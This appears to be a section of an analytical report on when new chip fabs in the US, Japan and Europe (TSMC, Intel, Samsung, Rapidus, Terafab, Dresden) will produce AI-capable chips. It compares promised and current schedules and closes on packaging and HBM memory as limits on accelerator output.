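TSMC added a third fab to its plan in April 2024, along with its preliminary subsidy. It broke ground in April 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*. The fab will make chips on the N2 and A16 processes, and TSMC's public target is volume production by the end of the decade.

That target is less precise than the more detailed reporting. Chen reports that tool move-in is scheduled for September 2027. If volume production follows nine to twelve months later, as TSMC has planned for the second fab, it would begin between mid-2028 and autumn 2028. If it takes two years, as it did at the first fab, it would begin in autumn 2029. Both estimates are consistent with the public target, which works as a latest date rather than a forecast.

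Late 2028 or the first half of 2029, the middle of that range, seems a fair estimate for volume production. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC expected to finalize the contract for the fab's mechanical and electrical systems by the end of 2025, which would leave a reasonable interval of about 21 months before the first machines arrive. According to TrendForce, Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC was preparing to bring N2 and newer processes to Arizona faster because of AI demand. But N2 uses a transistor structure that TSMC hasn't yet made in Arizona, so its engineers there will have less experience with it.

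AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server CPUs on the 2-nanometre process in Arizona. It already sells CPUs of that generation made elsewhere, but hasn't announced a date for the Arizona-made version. TSMC designed A16 largely for data center processors, so accelerators are a natural product for this fab, but no company has publicly said it will make a particular accelerator there.

### Fabs four and five, and the $265 billion plan

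In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for a fourth fab. By April it had started the first stages of construction, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TSMC has assigned N2 and A16 to this fab as well. It began the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 and has given no production date for it. TSMC expects eventually to run A14, the node after N2, across its two Phoenix campuses, and AMD says it will use A14 in Arizona for future products.

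The third fab's schedule gives a rough idea of when the fourth and fifth could open. If that schedule holds, tools will arrive 29 months after groundbreaking. At the same pace, they would reach the fourth fab around September 2028 and the fifth around May 2029. Another year of installation and qualification would put volume production in late 2029 for the fourth and in spring 2030 for the fifth. The date for the fifth is a year later than the fast case for a fab begun in December 2026, which assumed that TSMC would build without a pause. These dates are extrapolated from a single fab, which is also unfinished.

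TSMC's plan for Arizona is vaguer beyond the fifth fab. Its commitment there grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The $165 billion plan included six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. Accounts differ on what the latest $100 billion adds.

- Arizona officials, in an announcement that the City of Phoenix also carried, count four more fabs, for a total of ten fabs and two packaging plants.
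- NIST counts four additional "manufacturing facilities", for a total of 12 semiconductor and packaging facilities.
- SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two of the four new plants will use 2-nanometre or newer processes.
- Wei told analysts that there would probably be "four or more" and confirmed that the number includes packaging plants.

Six fabs, two packaging plants and four new buildings add up to the total of 12, but the sources disagree about how many of the new buildings are fabs. Wei's answer is the most authoritative. If it is right, Arizona's total of ten logic fabs is too high unless TSMC builds more than four new plants. Eight logic fabs and four packaging plants would fit both Wei's answer and SiliconANGLE's account.

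The amount invested is a poor guide to output. TSMC says that N2 capacity costs substantially more per unit to build than N3 capacity, and that A14 will cost more again. A billion dollars therefore buys fewer wafers per month with each new node, though each wafer can hold more computing power.

Much of this will arrive after 2030. Even under the earlier $165 billion plan, construction was due to continue beyond 2030, according to the Phoenix Business Journal. Patel and colleagues mention industry rumours that construction of six more phases would start in 2032, bringing the site to 12. Wei has made the schedule conditional on the market, and said in July that demand would probably stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, as Chan reports. A fab that TSMC hasn't begun by 2028 would open around the end of that period.

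### TSMC in Texas

Wei confirmed in October 2026 that TSMC had sent teams to evaluate sites in Texas, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The company has since applied for a tax reduction on a $22.6 billion campus south of College Station that would have one or more fabs for 2-nanometre or newer chips. The state's calculations assume construction from 2027 to 2031, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). The school board will hold a hearing on 10 December. The governor and the school district must approve the tax agreement, and TSMC would still have to decide whether to build. TSMC is also considering a new plot in Arizona, according to its application.

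Downing (2026), in *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, reports that the filing for the plan puts the start of production in 2031. The filing also budgets $14 billion for tools and equipment, mostly in 2030. If TSMC buys most of its machines that year, it can't ship many chips before 2031, so 2031 is credible as the earliest date.

The local tax reduction would save TSMC an estimated $354 million over 20 years, or 1.6% of the project's cost. The federal credit would be worth more than 20 times as much if all the spending qualified. But a plant begun in 2027 would miss the federal deadline unless Congress extended it or TSMC did enough early work to count as starting in 2026. Because the credit is so much larger, whether TSMC can get it may matter more to the project than the school board's vote.

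*TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) describes development documents for a $45 billion project with two fabs in Sherman, north of Dallas. The documents don't name the manufacturer. The project could be an alternative to College Station, an addition to it or another company's plan.

### Intel

Intel's Arizona plant is the only place in the United States where a company makes chips in volume on its own newest process. Intel announced two new fabs there in March 2021 and planned to start production in 2024 on a process called 20A. It later dropped 20A as a product and moved to 18A. The first fab, Fab 52, entered mass production about a year late, in October 2025, shortly before a TSMC earnings call described in SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

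Fab 52 makes CPUs, starting with Panther Lake for laptops and Clearwater Forest for servers. TSMC makes Intel's own AI accelerator, Gaudi 3. Intel's fabs could make accelerators if an outside customer ordered them on Intel's 18A process or its successor, but the customer would first have to adapt its design to Intel's process, which takes years. Intel's finance chief said in October 2025 that 18A yields were high enough to supply customers but too low for normal profit margins.

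Intel's Ohio project has fallen further behind its original schedule than any other in the American programme. Intel announced two fabs near Columbus in January 2022 and promised production in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed production to 2030 or 2031 at the first fab and to 2032 at the second. In July 2025 it said it would slow construction further to match demand.

The subsidy now gives Intel less reason to avoid this delay. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, using grant money that it had promised but not yet paid. The new terms gave Intel, which badly needed cash, about $5.7 billion sooner. They also removed the project milestones from its original award, so Intel doesn't have to make progress in Ohio to receive the money.

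### Samsung in Taylor, Texas

Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor in November 2021 and planned to start operations in the second half of 2024. It had trouble finding customers, postponed the opening and changed the plan from 4-nanometre to 2-nanometre chips. In October 2025 it was aiming to begin operations in 2026, about two years later than first planned. Volume production comes after that, so even if the plant opens on the new schedule, it might not supply many chips before 2027.

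Samsung's Taylor plant found its main customer in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip. Tesla wants AI6, an AI processor, mainly for cars and robots, and any use in data centers would be secondary. Samsung may struggle to attract the companies that design the largest accelerators, because moving a design from TSMC's N5 to Samsung's 2-nanometre process is much harder than moving it to TSMC's N3, as SemiWiki points out. A shortage at TSMC makes that effort more worthwhile and is probably Taylor's best chance of supplying AI data centers.

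### Terafab

The new entrant in 2026 is Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's company SpaceX plans to build in Texas. In June the local county approved a 35-year property tax exemption for the $55 billion project (Uko, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption*). Terafab would most likely make AI chips for Musk's own companies.

It is still unclear who would run Terafab. In October, Musk wrote on X that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it, ABC News reports. Later that month, Wei said TSMC was discussing a role in Terafab but must operate any plant it joins.

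The schedule depends heavily on that dispute. TSMC could bring a working process, and first wafers could then come around 2029 or 2030, judging by construction times for other American fabs. SpaceX has never run a leading-edge fab, and without a partner it would have to license a process or develop one. Even TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process to full production, so a Terafab that starts from nothing would be unlikely to matter much before the early 2030s.

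### How far American fabs lag behind Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona fabs open with processes that its Taiwan fabs have already run for years, and the time lag is longer for the second fab than for the first. The first fab began volume production of N4 chips in 2024, when Taiwan had been making them for more than two years and its newest node was N3. The second will open with N3 almost five years after Taiwan did, when N2 will have been in volume production there for nearly two years.

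The gap between TSMC's Arizona and Taiwan plants should narrow with the third Arizona plant. TSMC began volume production of N2, its 2-nanometre process, in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, so a start in late 2028 or early 2029 would put Arizona about three years behind. But TSMC has scheduled A14, its next full node, for volume production in 2028, and two refined versions, A13 and A12, for 2029. Arizona will probably still be one full node behind when it produces its first 2-nanometre wafers.

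TSMC's American fabs lag behind its Taiwanese ones partly because the company develops its processes in Taiwan and wants early production near its researchers. Taiwan's government also restricts what TSMC may take abroad. Its N−1 rule required overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described a stricter version, N−2, that would require a gap of two generations.

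The effect of N−2 depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC describes A14 as a full-node step from N2, which suggests that A16 is a variant of N2 rather than a separate generation. By that count, N2 would be only one generation behind A14 in 2028, and TSMC couldn't make it in Arizona under N−2 until A14's successor arrived. If officials count A16 separately, N2 would qualify as soon as A14 entered production. The third fab's schedule seems to depend on officials counting A16 separately or granting an exemption.

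The effect on A14 could be larger. The full steps from N3 to N2 and from N2 to A14 each take TSMC about three years. At that pace, A14's successor would arrive around 2031 and the one after it around 2034. A14 could then start in Arizona in about 2031 under N−1, but not until about 2034 under N−2. The fifth fab could still open in 2030 with N2 or A16 and upgrade later. Taiwan could also relax the rule under American pressure, and the January trade deal shows that Washington has leverage.

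AI accelerators often use a slightly older process than the newest one, so a one-node lag at US plants matters less for AI. Intel's 18A is an exception to this lag because Intel develops its processes in the United States instead of copying them from an older plant abroad, but its 18A fab has so far made CPUs rather than AI accelerators.

### Promised and current dates

The dates below are for volume production unless otherwise noted in the table. The entries for Intel's Ohio site and Samsung's Taylor plant are based on schedules the companies gave in 2025.

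| Plant | Node | First promised date | Current date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | N4 (originally 5-nanometre) | 2024 | Achieved in fourth quarter of 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | N3 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | About 1 year |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | N2, A16 | By end of decade | By end of decade (target); tool move-in September 2027 | None so far |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 4 | N2, A16 | None published | None published; late 2029 at fab 3's pace | Not measurable |
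| TSMC Arizona, fab 5 | Not confirmed; A14 planned for the site | None published | None published; spring 2030 at fab 3's pace | Not measurable |
| TSMC, College Station | 2-nanometre or newer | 2031, if built | 2031, if built | None so far |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A (originally 20A) | 2024 | Achieved in October 2025 | About 1 year |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | Not confirmed | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (target) | 5–6 years |
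| Samsung, Taylor | 2-nanometre (originally 4-nanometre) | Second half of 2024 (start of operations) | 2026 (target for start of operations) | About 2 years |
| SpaceX, Terafab | Not confirmed | None published | None published | Not measurable |

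## Japan and Europe: which plants will make what, and when

Japan has two projects that could make AI processors this decade: TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto and a plant in Hokkaido run by a new company called Rapidus. Neither is in volume production yet. The European Union already has a fairly advanced Intel fab in Ireland, but its largest new subsidized fab, in Dresden, will make chips for cars and industrial machines.

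### How Japan pays for fabs

Japan began subsidizing fabs under amendments to two laws that took effect on 1 March 2022, five months before the United States enacted the CHIPS Act. According to METI Kyushu, a regional bureau of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), Japan has budgeted about ¥2.2 trillion under the amendments, or roughly $14 billion at early 2026 exchange rates. NEDO, the state agency that distributes the money, covers up to half the cost of a plant and pays after the company has reported its spending.

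By September 2025 METI had approved seven plans. Five were for memory chips and two were for TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto. Rapidus gets its money separately, through a research programme and, since 2026, government purchases of its shares.

JEITA, the trade association for Japan's electronics industry, recalls that critics used to mock the country's chip policy as slow, small and unrealistic. Its *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026) praises the policy since 2022 for its speed and generous funding. The industry receives the money, so its approval is to be expected, but the dates of the first plant do support the point about speed.

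### TSMC's first Kumamoto fab

TSMC and Sony announced the first fab in November 2021. In June 2022 METI approved a plan under which investment began that April and the first chips would ship in December 2024. TSMC held the opening ceremony in February 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026), and mass production started late that year, as planned. Patel and colleagues date high-volume production to 2025, which is consistent with the plan because output was due to start while machines were still arriving.

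The Kumamoto fab is known for speed mostly because it is compared with TSMC's first Arizona fab, which took about three and a half years. Kumamoto took 32 months from the start of investment to the first shipments, longer than the 19-month average VerWey found for Japanese fabs, but it kept to its schedule throughout.

Several things made the project easier. TSMC had been running its 28-nanometre process in Taiwan since 2011, so it had little left to learn. Construction crews worked around the clock. Sony, a shareholder and the main customer, already made chips nearby and was to supply 200 of the 1,700 workers. Another 300 were to come from Taiwan. METI approved up to ¥476 billion in subsidies within three months of the start of investment, so TSMC didn't have to put up an empty building and wait to see what the government would offer.

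TSMC gave similar reasons for building again in Kumamoto. METI's summary of the plan for the second fab lists Japan's quick decisions on support, fast construction, and good suppliers and workers. TSMC had reason to praise Japan because it was applying for up to ¥732 billion, but it did choose to build there again.

The first fab's speed does almost nothing for AI compute because its processes are too old. The original plan was for 55,000 wafers per month, split between 22/28-nanometre and 12/16-nanometre chips. In October 2026 METI approved a change under which the fab will stop making the 12/16-nanometre chips and produce 45,000 wafers per month of 22–28-nanometre chips only, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026).

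Companies once made AI accelerators on 12/16-nanometre-class processes. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, used a 12-nanometre TSMC process and performs about 125 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, while drawing 300 watts. The H100 is almost exactly the same size, uses a process from the 5-nanometre family, and performs about 990 trillion while drawing 700 watts. The H100 is therefore about eight times as fast, and more than three times as fast per watt. Better design explains part of the gain, but a data center with limited electricity would still have little reason to buy a new chip made on the old process.

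### The second Kumamoto fab

TSMC has changed the second fab's node, size and opening date since METI first approved it in February 2024. TSMC originally planned to make 6-nanometre and 12-nanometre chips there, at 48,000 wafers per month, plus some 40-nanometre chips that the subsidy didn't cover. The first shipments were due in the fourth quarter of 2027.

Demand for car chips then proved weak, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan* (2026) reports that on 5 February 2026 Wei told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the fab would make 3-nanometre chips instead because of growing AI demand. Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* points out that TSMC had known of the plan for at least a month or two and announced it the week before Takaichi faced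 an election. The timing may well have been political, but poor car chip sales and TSMC's shortage of 3-nanometre capacity are enough to explain the switch.

The new plan is much smaller. In March 2026 Taiwan's government approved a capacity of 15,000 wafers per month, with tool installation and production starting in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan and Reuters' *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production launch in Japan in 2028* (2026). METI's approval in October covers a first phase of 6,000 wafers per month, with production from December 2028. This first phase has an eighth of the capacity in the 2024 plan and less than a third of what TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab.

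The 6,000 wafers are probably the first part of the 15,000. Newtalk reports that TSMC intends to expand the fab if Japan provides more support, and that the size of the subsidy will determine the final capacity. METI has included the money in its budget request for the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. This is a rare case in which a government can still decide how many AI-capable wafers a plant will make, not just where.

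Starting production in December 2028 would be about a year later than originally planned. It would also leave less than a year between tool installation and production, the same tight interval that TSMC has allowed for its second Arizona fab. If the ramp then takes one to two years, the first phase will reach full capacity between late 2029 and late 2030.

TSMC can add the same kind of capacity sooner in Taiwan. Judging by the date in Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, the new fab in Tainan is due to start production at least five months before the second Kumamoto fab, even though TSMC announced the Tainan fab eight months after the Kumamoto switch.

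The second fab's limitation is its small size. Its 3-nanometre process is good enough for competitive accelerators, since Nvidia's Rubin uses the same class of process. Taiwan's restrictions on exporting technology shouldn't be an obstacle either. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips in Taiwan in 2028, and 3-nanometre technology would then be two full nodes behind, which satisfies even the strict N−2 rule.

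### Rapidus's technology and schedule

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. At the time, the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were in the 40-nanometre class, so the company is trying to skip several generations.

Rapidus licenses its process from IBM, which showed a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021. The process uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. TSMC's N2 uses the same general structure. IBM handed its fabs to another company in 2015 and now only does chip research, so no one has run its process in volume, and Rapidus has to make it commercial without a working fab to copy.

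Rapidus's early steps went quickly. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2023, it chose its site in the city of Chitose, signed its partnership with IBM and ordered an EUV tool, according to METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026). It broke ground in September 2023 and received the EUV tool in December 2024, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). The pilot line, a small production line for developing the process, started in April 2025, according to Design & Reuse. Rapidus had working transistors three months later.

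Rapidus aims to begin volume production of 2-nanometre chips in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). It plans to start at 6,000 wafers per month and reach 25,000 about a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025) reports that the company also hopes to break ground on a second fab as early as fiscal 2027 and to make 1.4-nanometre chips in 2029.

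Rapidus's schedule for AI chips slipped in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, summarizes a Nikkei report that Rapidus will start with limited volumes of standard chips for uses such as cars and robots, and will not begin full-scale production of chips for AI data centers until fiscal 2028 or later. The reason is the process design kit, the rules that chip designers follow. Rapidus had planned to release both the standard and high-performance kits by March 2027. It now expects to deliver the standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028.

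This change reverses the company's strategy. According to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, Rapidus planned to win orders for AI data center chips first, then expand into cars and robots.

Even fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, looks early for AI chips in quantity, and 2029 or 2030 is more realistic. If the high-performance design kit arrives in early 2028, and customers then need at least a year for design and half a year for testing, the first production orders would come in the second half of 2029. Customers can save some time by starting with an unfinished kit, and some are already making test chips.

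### Rapidus's money and customers

METI has approved up to ¥2.35 trillion in research funding for Rapidus for fiscal years 2022 to 2026. The government has also bought ¥250 billion of Rapidus shares, bringing the total to the ¥2.6 trillion reported by TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is about $17 billion at early 2026 exchange rates, or two and a half times the CHIPS Act grant TSMC received for three Arizona fabs.

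Rapidus needs more money than it has raised so far. According to METI, its plan requires more than ¥4 trillion for the 2-nanometre generation and at least ¥3 trillion for the next. Rapidus wants about ¥1 trillion of this from private shareholders and more than ¥2 trillion from private loans, partly with state guarantees. METI's April 2026 briefing reports that 32 private investors put in ¥167.6 billion in February 2026, which was more than the expected ¥130 billion but only about a sixth of the goal for private equity.

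The Japanese government is unlikely to let Rapidus run out of money soon. It holds a golden share, which lets it veto important decisions, and it can raise its voting power above two thirds if the company gets into serious trouble. In October the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said Japan was ready to support Rapidus until it could stand on its own, Faisal reports.

Finding customers is a harder problem. Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies in April 2026, and about ten had reached the rough price estimate stage, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Most are foreign, and many want chips for AI or other heavy computing. As of July, James found no customer that had committed to buying in volume. TrendForce reports that Fujitsu plans to have Rapidus make an AI chip for servers, but on the 1.4-nanometre process. That chip would come in 2029 at the earliest.

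### Can a new company ramp a 2-nanometre process on time?

Rapidus's supporters can point to a good record up to mid-2026. Outside experts reviewed the project for METI and judged its progress sufficient in both chipmaking and packaging, according to METI's June 2026 briefing. The market is also unusually favourable. Rapidus forecasts in its plan that global supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030. Rapidus has an incentive to forecast a shortage because it wants investors, but TSMC's expansion suggests that TSMC expects strong demand too.

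Rapidus also aims to learn faster by processing wafers one at a time, whereas ordinary fabs process many together in some steps, such as heating in a furnace. Processing wafers individually gives engineers data on each one and reduces waiting. If Rapidus could cut a wafer's time in the fab from four months to two, its engineers could run six full rounds of testing a year instead of three.

Processing wafers one at a time favours speed over volume, and Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, has said he won't change that policy. This may suit a small company that wants a few thousand specialized chips quickly, but it is less suited to AI developers, who buy accelerators by the hundred thousand.

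Most worryingly, Rapidus has struggled to produce working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, on its 2-nanometre process, according to Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). Faisal writes that the company missed an SRAM milestone in the summer. Rapidus hasn't confirmed this. A spokesperson called its research confidential and said the company was still working towards mass production in fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

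Rapidus can't sell any useful processor without working SRAM, which is a much harder test than a single transistor. Each bit normally needs six closely matched transistors. The H100's largest cache alone has 50 megabytes of SRAM, or about 400 million bits and 2.5 billion transistors. If one bit in a million failed, that cache would have about 400 bad bits. Designers include spare cells to replace some of them, but the failure rate still has to be very low.

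TSMC needs five to seven years for a new process. As a rough check, the same pace would bring Rapidus, whose project started in November 2022, to full production between late 2027 and late 2029. Rapidus plans to reach 25,000 wafers per month around the end of 2028, in the middle of that range, so its plan requires a new company to move about as fast as TSMC. IBM's earlier research gives Rapidus a head start, but the company has never ramped up a fab before.

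Rapidus could have some output by March 2028, especially if it counts a small number of standard chips as mass production, but a delay of a year would be unsurprising. After the February fundraising, Koike said the company couldn't feel secure about 2027 and compared its progress to being at the first of the ten stations on a Japanese mountain path.

### Europe's 20% target

The European Union wants to make 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030. Its main tool is the European Chips Act, which the European Commission proposed in February 2022 and which took effect in September 2023.

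The EU will almost certainly miss the target. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to reach it, citing the Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. To reach 20%, the EU would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity. The auditors also found that the Commission controls only about 5% of the €86 billion that the act is supposed to mobilize. National governments and companies are responsible for the rest.

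The AI boom has made the target harder to reach. METI's June briefing cites an industry forecast that the world chip market will grow by about 90% in 2026, to $1.5 trillion, mostly because of memory and processors for AI servers. Europe makes few of these. If the value of European production grew by 10% while the world market grew by 90%, a European share of 10% would fall to less than 6%.

Market share by value is also a poor measure of AI capacity. A euro of power chips for electric cars counts the same as a euro of AI processors, so Europe could in theory reach 20% without making any AI accelerators.

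The Commission planned to propose a successor law, Chips Act 2.0, in 2026. The first act took 19 months from proposal to law. At that pace, the successor would take effect between August 2027 and July 2028. A company that waited for it before applying for permits would then need 34 months, by Exyte's estimate for Europe, so it would produce its first wafers between mid-2030 and spring 2031. The successor might still help projects already under way, but it comes too late to create a new leading-edge fab this decade.

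### Dresden

TSMC's European fab is a joint venture with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which will buy its chips. TSMC owns 70% and the others 10% each. The partners announced the project in August 2023. A year later the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid, and the partners broke ground on the same day. They plan to make 40,000 wafers per month on 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre processes, with production starting by the end of 2027 and full capacity in 2029.

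That start date looks a little tight. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that builders were still working on the shell of the Dresden fab. TSMC's second Arizona fab will need roughly two years to go from a finished structure to volume production. The Dresden fab could go faster because its older processes are easier to install, but a slip into 2028 wouldn't be surprising.

It would hardly matter for AI, because Dresden's most advanced process is in the same class as the one used for the V100 nearly a decade ago. Patel and colleagues add that the partners plan only one phase, with no more advanced fab to follow.

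### Intel in Magdeburg and Ireland

Intel's project in Magdeburg, Germany, was Europe's best chance of a new leading-edge fab. In March 2022 Intel announced two fabs there for €17 billion and planned to start production in 2027. By June 2023 the cost had risen to €30 billion, and the German government had agreed to pay about €10 billion of it. Intel postponed the project by about two years in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, before construction of the fabs began.

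Germany had offered to pay about a third of the cost, so a shortage of subsidy can't explain this. Intel was losing money, and its chipmaking business lacked outside customers, which a construction grant doesn't provide. The same problems delayed its fabs in Ohio.

Intel's existing plant in Leixlip, near Dublin, is the most advanced volume fab in the EU. Its newest building, Fab 34, began volume production on the Intel 4 process in September 2023 and later added Intel 3, an improved version. Both processes use EUV tools and are close enough to TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre classes to make a respectable accelerator. Intel uses them mainly for its own laptop and server CPUs.

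An outside company could order accelerators from Intel's Fab 34 in Ireland, but a customer willing to redesign its chips for Intel would more likely choose the newer 18A process in Arizona. Fab 34 therefore supports AI data centers by making server CPUs, and will probably continue to do so. Intel began building it in 2019, well before the Chips Act, so it is weak evidence of whether Europe's subsidies work.

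Europe's remaining leading-edge effort is in research. The Chips Act helps pay for a pilot line at imec, a research institute in Belgium. The line will develop processes beyond 2 nanometres but won't sell chips in volume. Rapidus works with imec on printing 2-nanometre patterns with EUV tools, which come from the Netherlands. European know-how may therefore reach volume production in Hokkaido before it does anywhere in the EU.

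None of the fabs for which the Commission had approved state aid by the end of 2025 was for leading-edge logic.

### From decision to money to construction

Japan moved faster than the EU on its first plant, but the advantage did not last.

| Plant | Announced | Public money approved | Construction began | First production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 1 | November 2021 | June 2022 | April 2022 | December 2024 |
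| Rapidus, Chitose | November 2022 | November 2022 (first award) | September 2023 | October 2027 to March 2028 (target) |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | February 2024 | February 2024; October 2026 for the 3-nanometre plan | 2025 | December 2028 (target) |
| TSMC-led fab, Dresden | August 2023 | August 2024 | August 2024 | Late 2027 (target) |
| Intel, Magdeburg | March 2022 | Agreed with Germany in June 2023, never finally approved | Never | Cancelled |

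The first Kumamoto fab secured its subsidy seven months after it was announced, and the Dresden fab took twelve. In Japan one ministry can evaluate a project and approve the subsidy, while in the EU a national government has to find the money and the Commission then has to decide whether the aid would distort competition. Kumamoto took 37 months from announcement to first production, and Dresden will take about 52 if it meets its target.

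The second Kumamoto fab complicates this comparison, because quick approval couldn't make up for weak demand. METI approved the subsidy in the same month that TSMC announced the plant, yet the plant will need 58 months to reach production, longer than Dresden. TSMC slowed down because customers didn't want the chips it had planned to make, and it then had to prepare for a different process.

### Late plants and irrelevant plants

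More money or more engineers might help a late plant, but a plant designed for the wrong process needs a different plan. TSMC changed the process for its second Kumamoto fab before installing any machines, which delayed the fab by about a year and, for now, cut the number of planned wafers by seven eighths. A similar change in Dresden seems very unlikely, because TSMC's partners there joined to get older chips for cars and industry.

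AI servers also need some of those older chips, such as power controllers and other simple parts. A bad enough shortage could delay server deliveries, but extra supply adds computing power only if a lack of these parts is holding up deliveries.

In the table below, capacity is in wafers per month, and dates in the future are targets.

| Plant | Node | Planned capacity | Current date | Use for AI |
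|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 1 | 22–28-nanometre | 45,000 | In production since December 2024 | On time, but too old for competitive accelerators |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | 3-nanometre | 6,000 in the first phase; 15,000 approved by Taiwan | December 2028 | Suitable for accelerators; about a year late and small |
| Rapidus, first fab | 2-nanometre | 6,000, rising to 25,000 | October 2027 to March 2028 for standard chips; fiscal 2028 or later for AI chips | Suitable if the process works; AI chips already delayed |
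| Rapidus, second fab | 1.4-nanometre | None published | 2029 | Suitable if built; Fujitsu plans an AI chip on this process |
| TSMC-led fab, Dresden | 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre | 40,000 | Late 2027 | Too old for competitive accelerators, whether on time or late |
| Intel Ireland, Fab 34 | Intel 4 and Intel 3 | None published | In production since September 2023 | Server CPUs; accelerators possible in principle |
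| Intel, Magdeburg | Not confirmed | None | Cancelled in July 2025 | None |

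## Packaging, memory and lithography machines: what else limits AI chip output

An AI accelerator combines processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging in fairly fixed proportions, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The number of accelerators that the industry can finish is

accelerators = min(L / l, H / h, P / p)

where L, H and P are the supplies of logic wafers, HBM and packaging, and l, h and p are the amounts that each accelerator needs. Suppose that one month's supply (the numbers are only illustrative) includes logic wafers for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 90,000 and HBM for 70,000. The industry can finish 70,000. A new fab that doubled the supply of logic wafers would leave that number unchanged and add a large pile of unused dies.

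Designers have put more memory in each AI chip, even though using less would stretch the scarce supply. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H200 has 141, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so the same amount of memory now supplies about half as many chips.

### What limited output in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

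To estimate what the four companies used, Epoch AI started from the number of chips each sold, which it infers mostly from revenue and typical prices. It added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, then converted the totals into components using die sizes, yields and the memory in each chip. It estimated the supply of each component separately:

- For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled up for other chipmakers. This gave 3.2–3.5 million wafers.
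- For HBM, it used Micron's public statements about the size of the market, which gave about $31.6 billion.
- For packaging, it used analysts' figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. This gave 580,000–625,000 wafers over the period.

Many of these inputs are guesses, so Epoch AI ran the calculation thousands of times with different plausible values and reported the middle result.

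Because AI already takes 90% of HBM, AI companies could gain little by outbidding other buyers. A chip designer short of HBM had to wait for memory makers to produce more. Advanced logic was different because phones, PCs and other products took nearly nine tenths of the wafers, and a designer could offer TSMC more money to get some of that capacity. The 90% share doesn't prove that HBM is scarce, since it has few uses outside AI and AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut.

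Epoch AI later estimated a slightly lower share for packaging, with the four companies taking 80–85% of CoWoS after TSMC expanded and about 11% of logic. It warns that the remainder includes unused capacity, companies it doesn't track and errors in its own model. Even with these caveats, the four companies' share of packaging is far larger than their share of logic.

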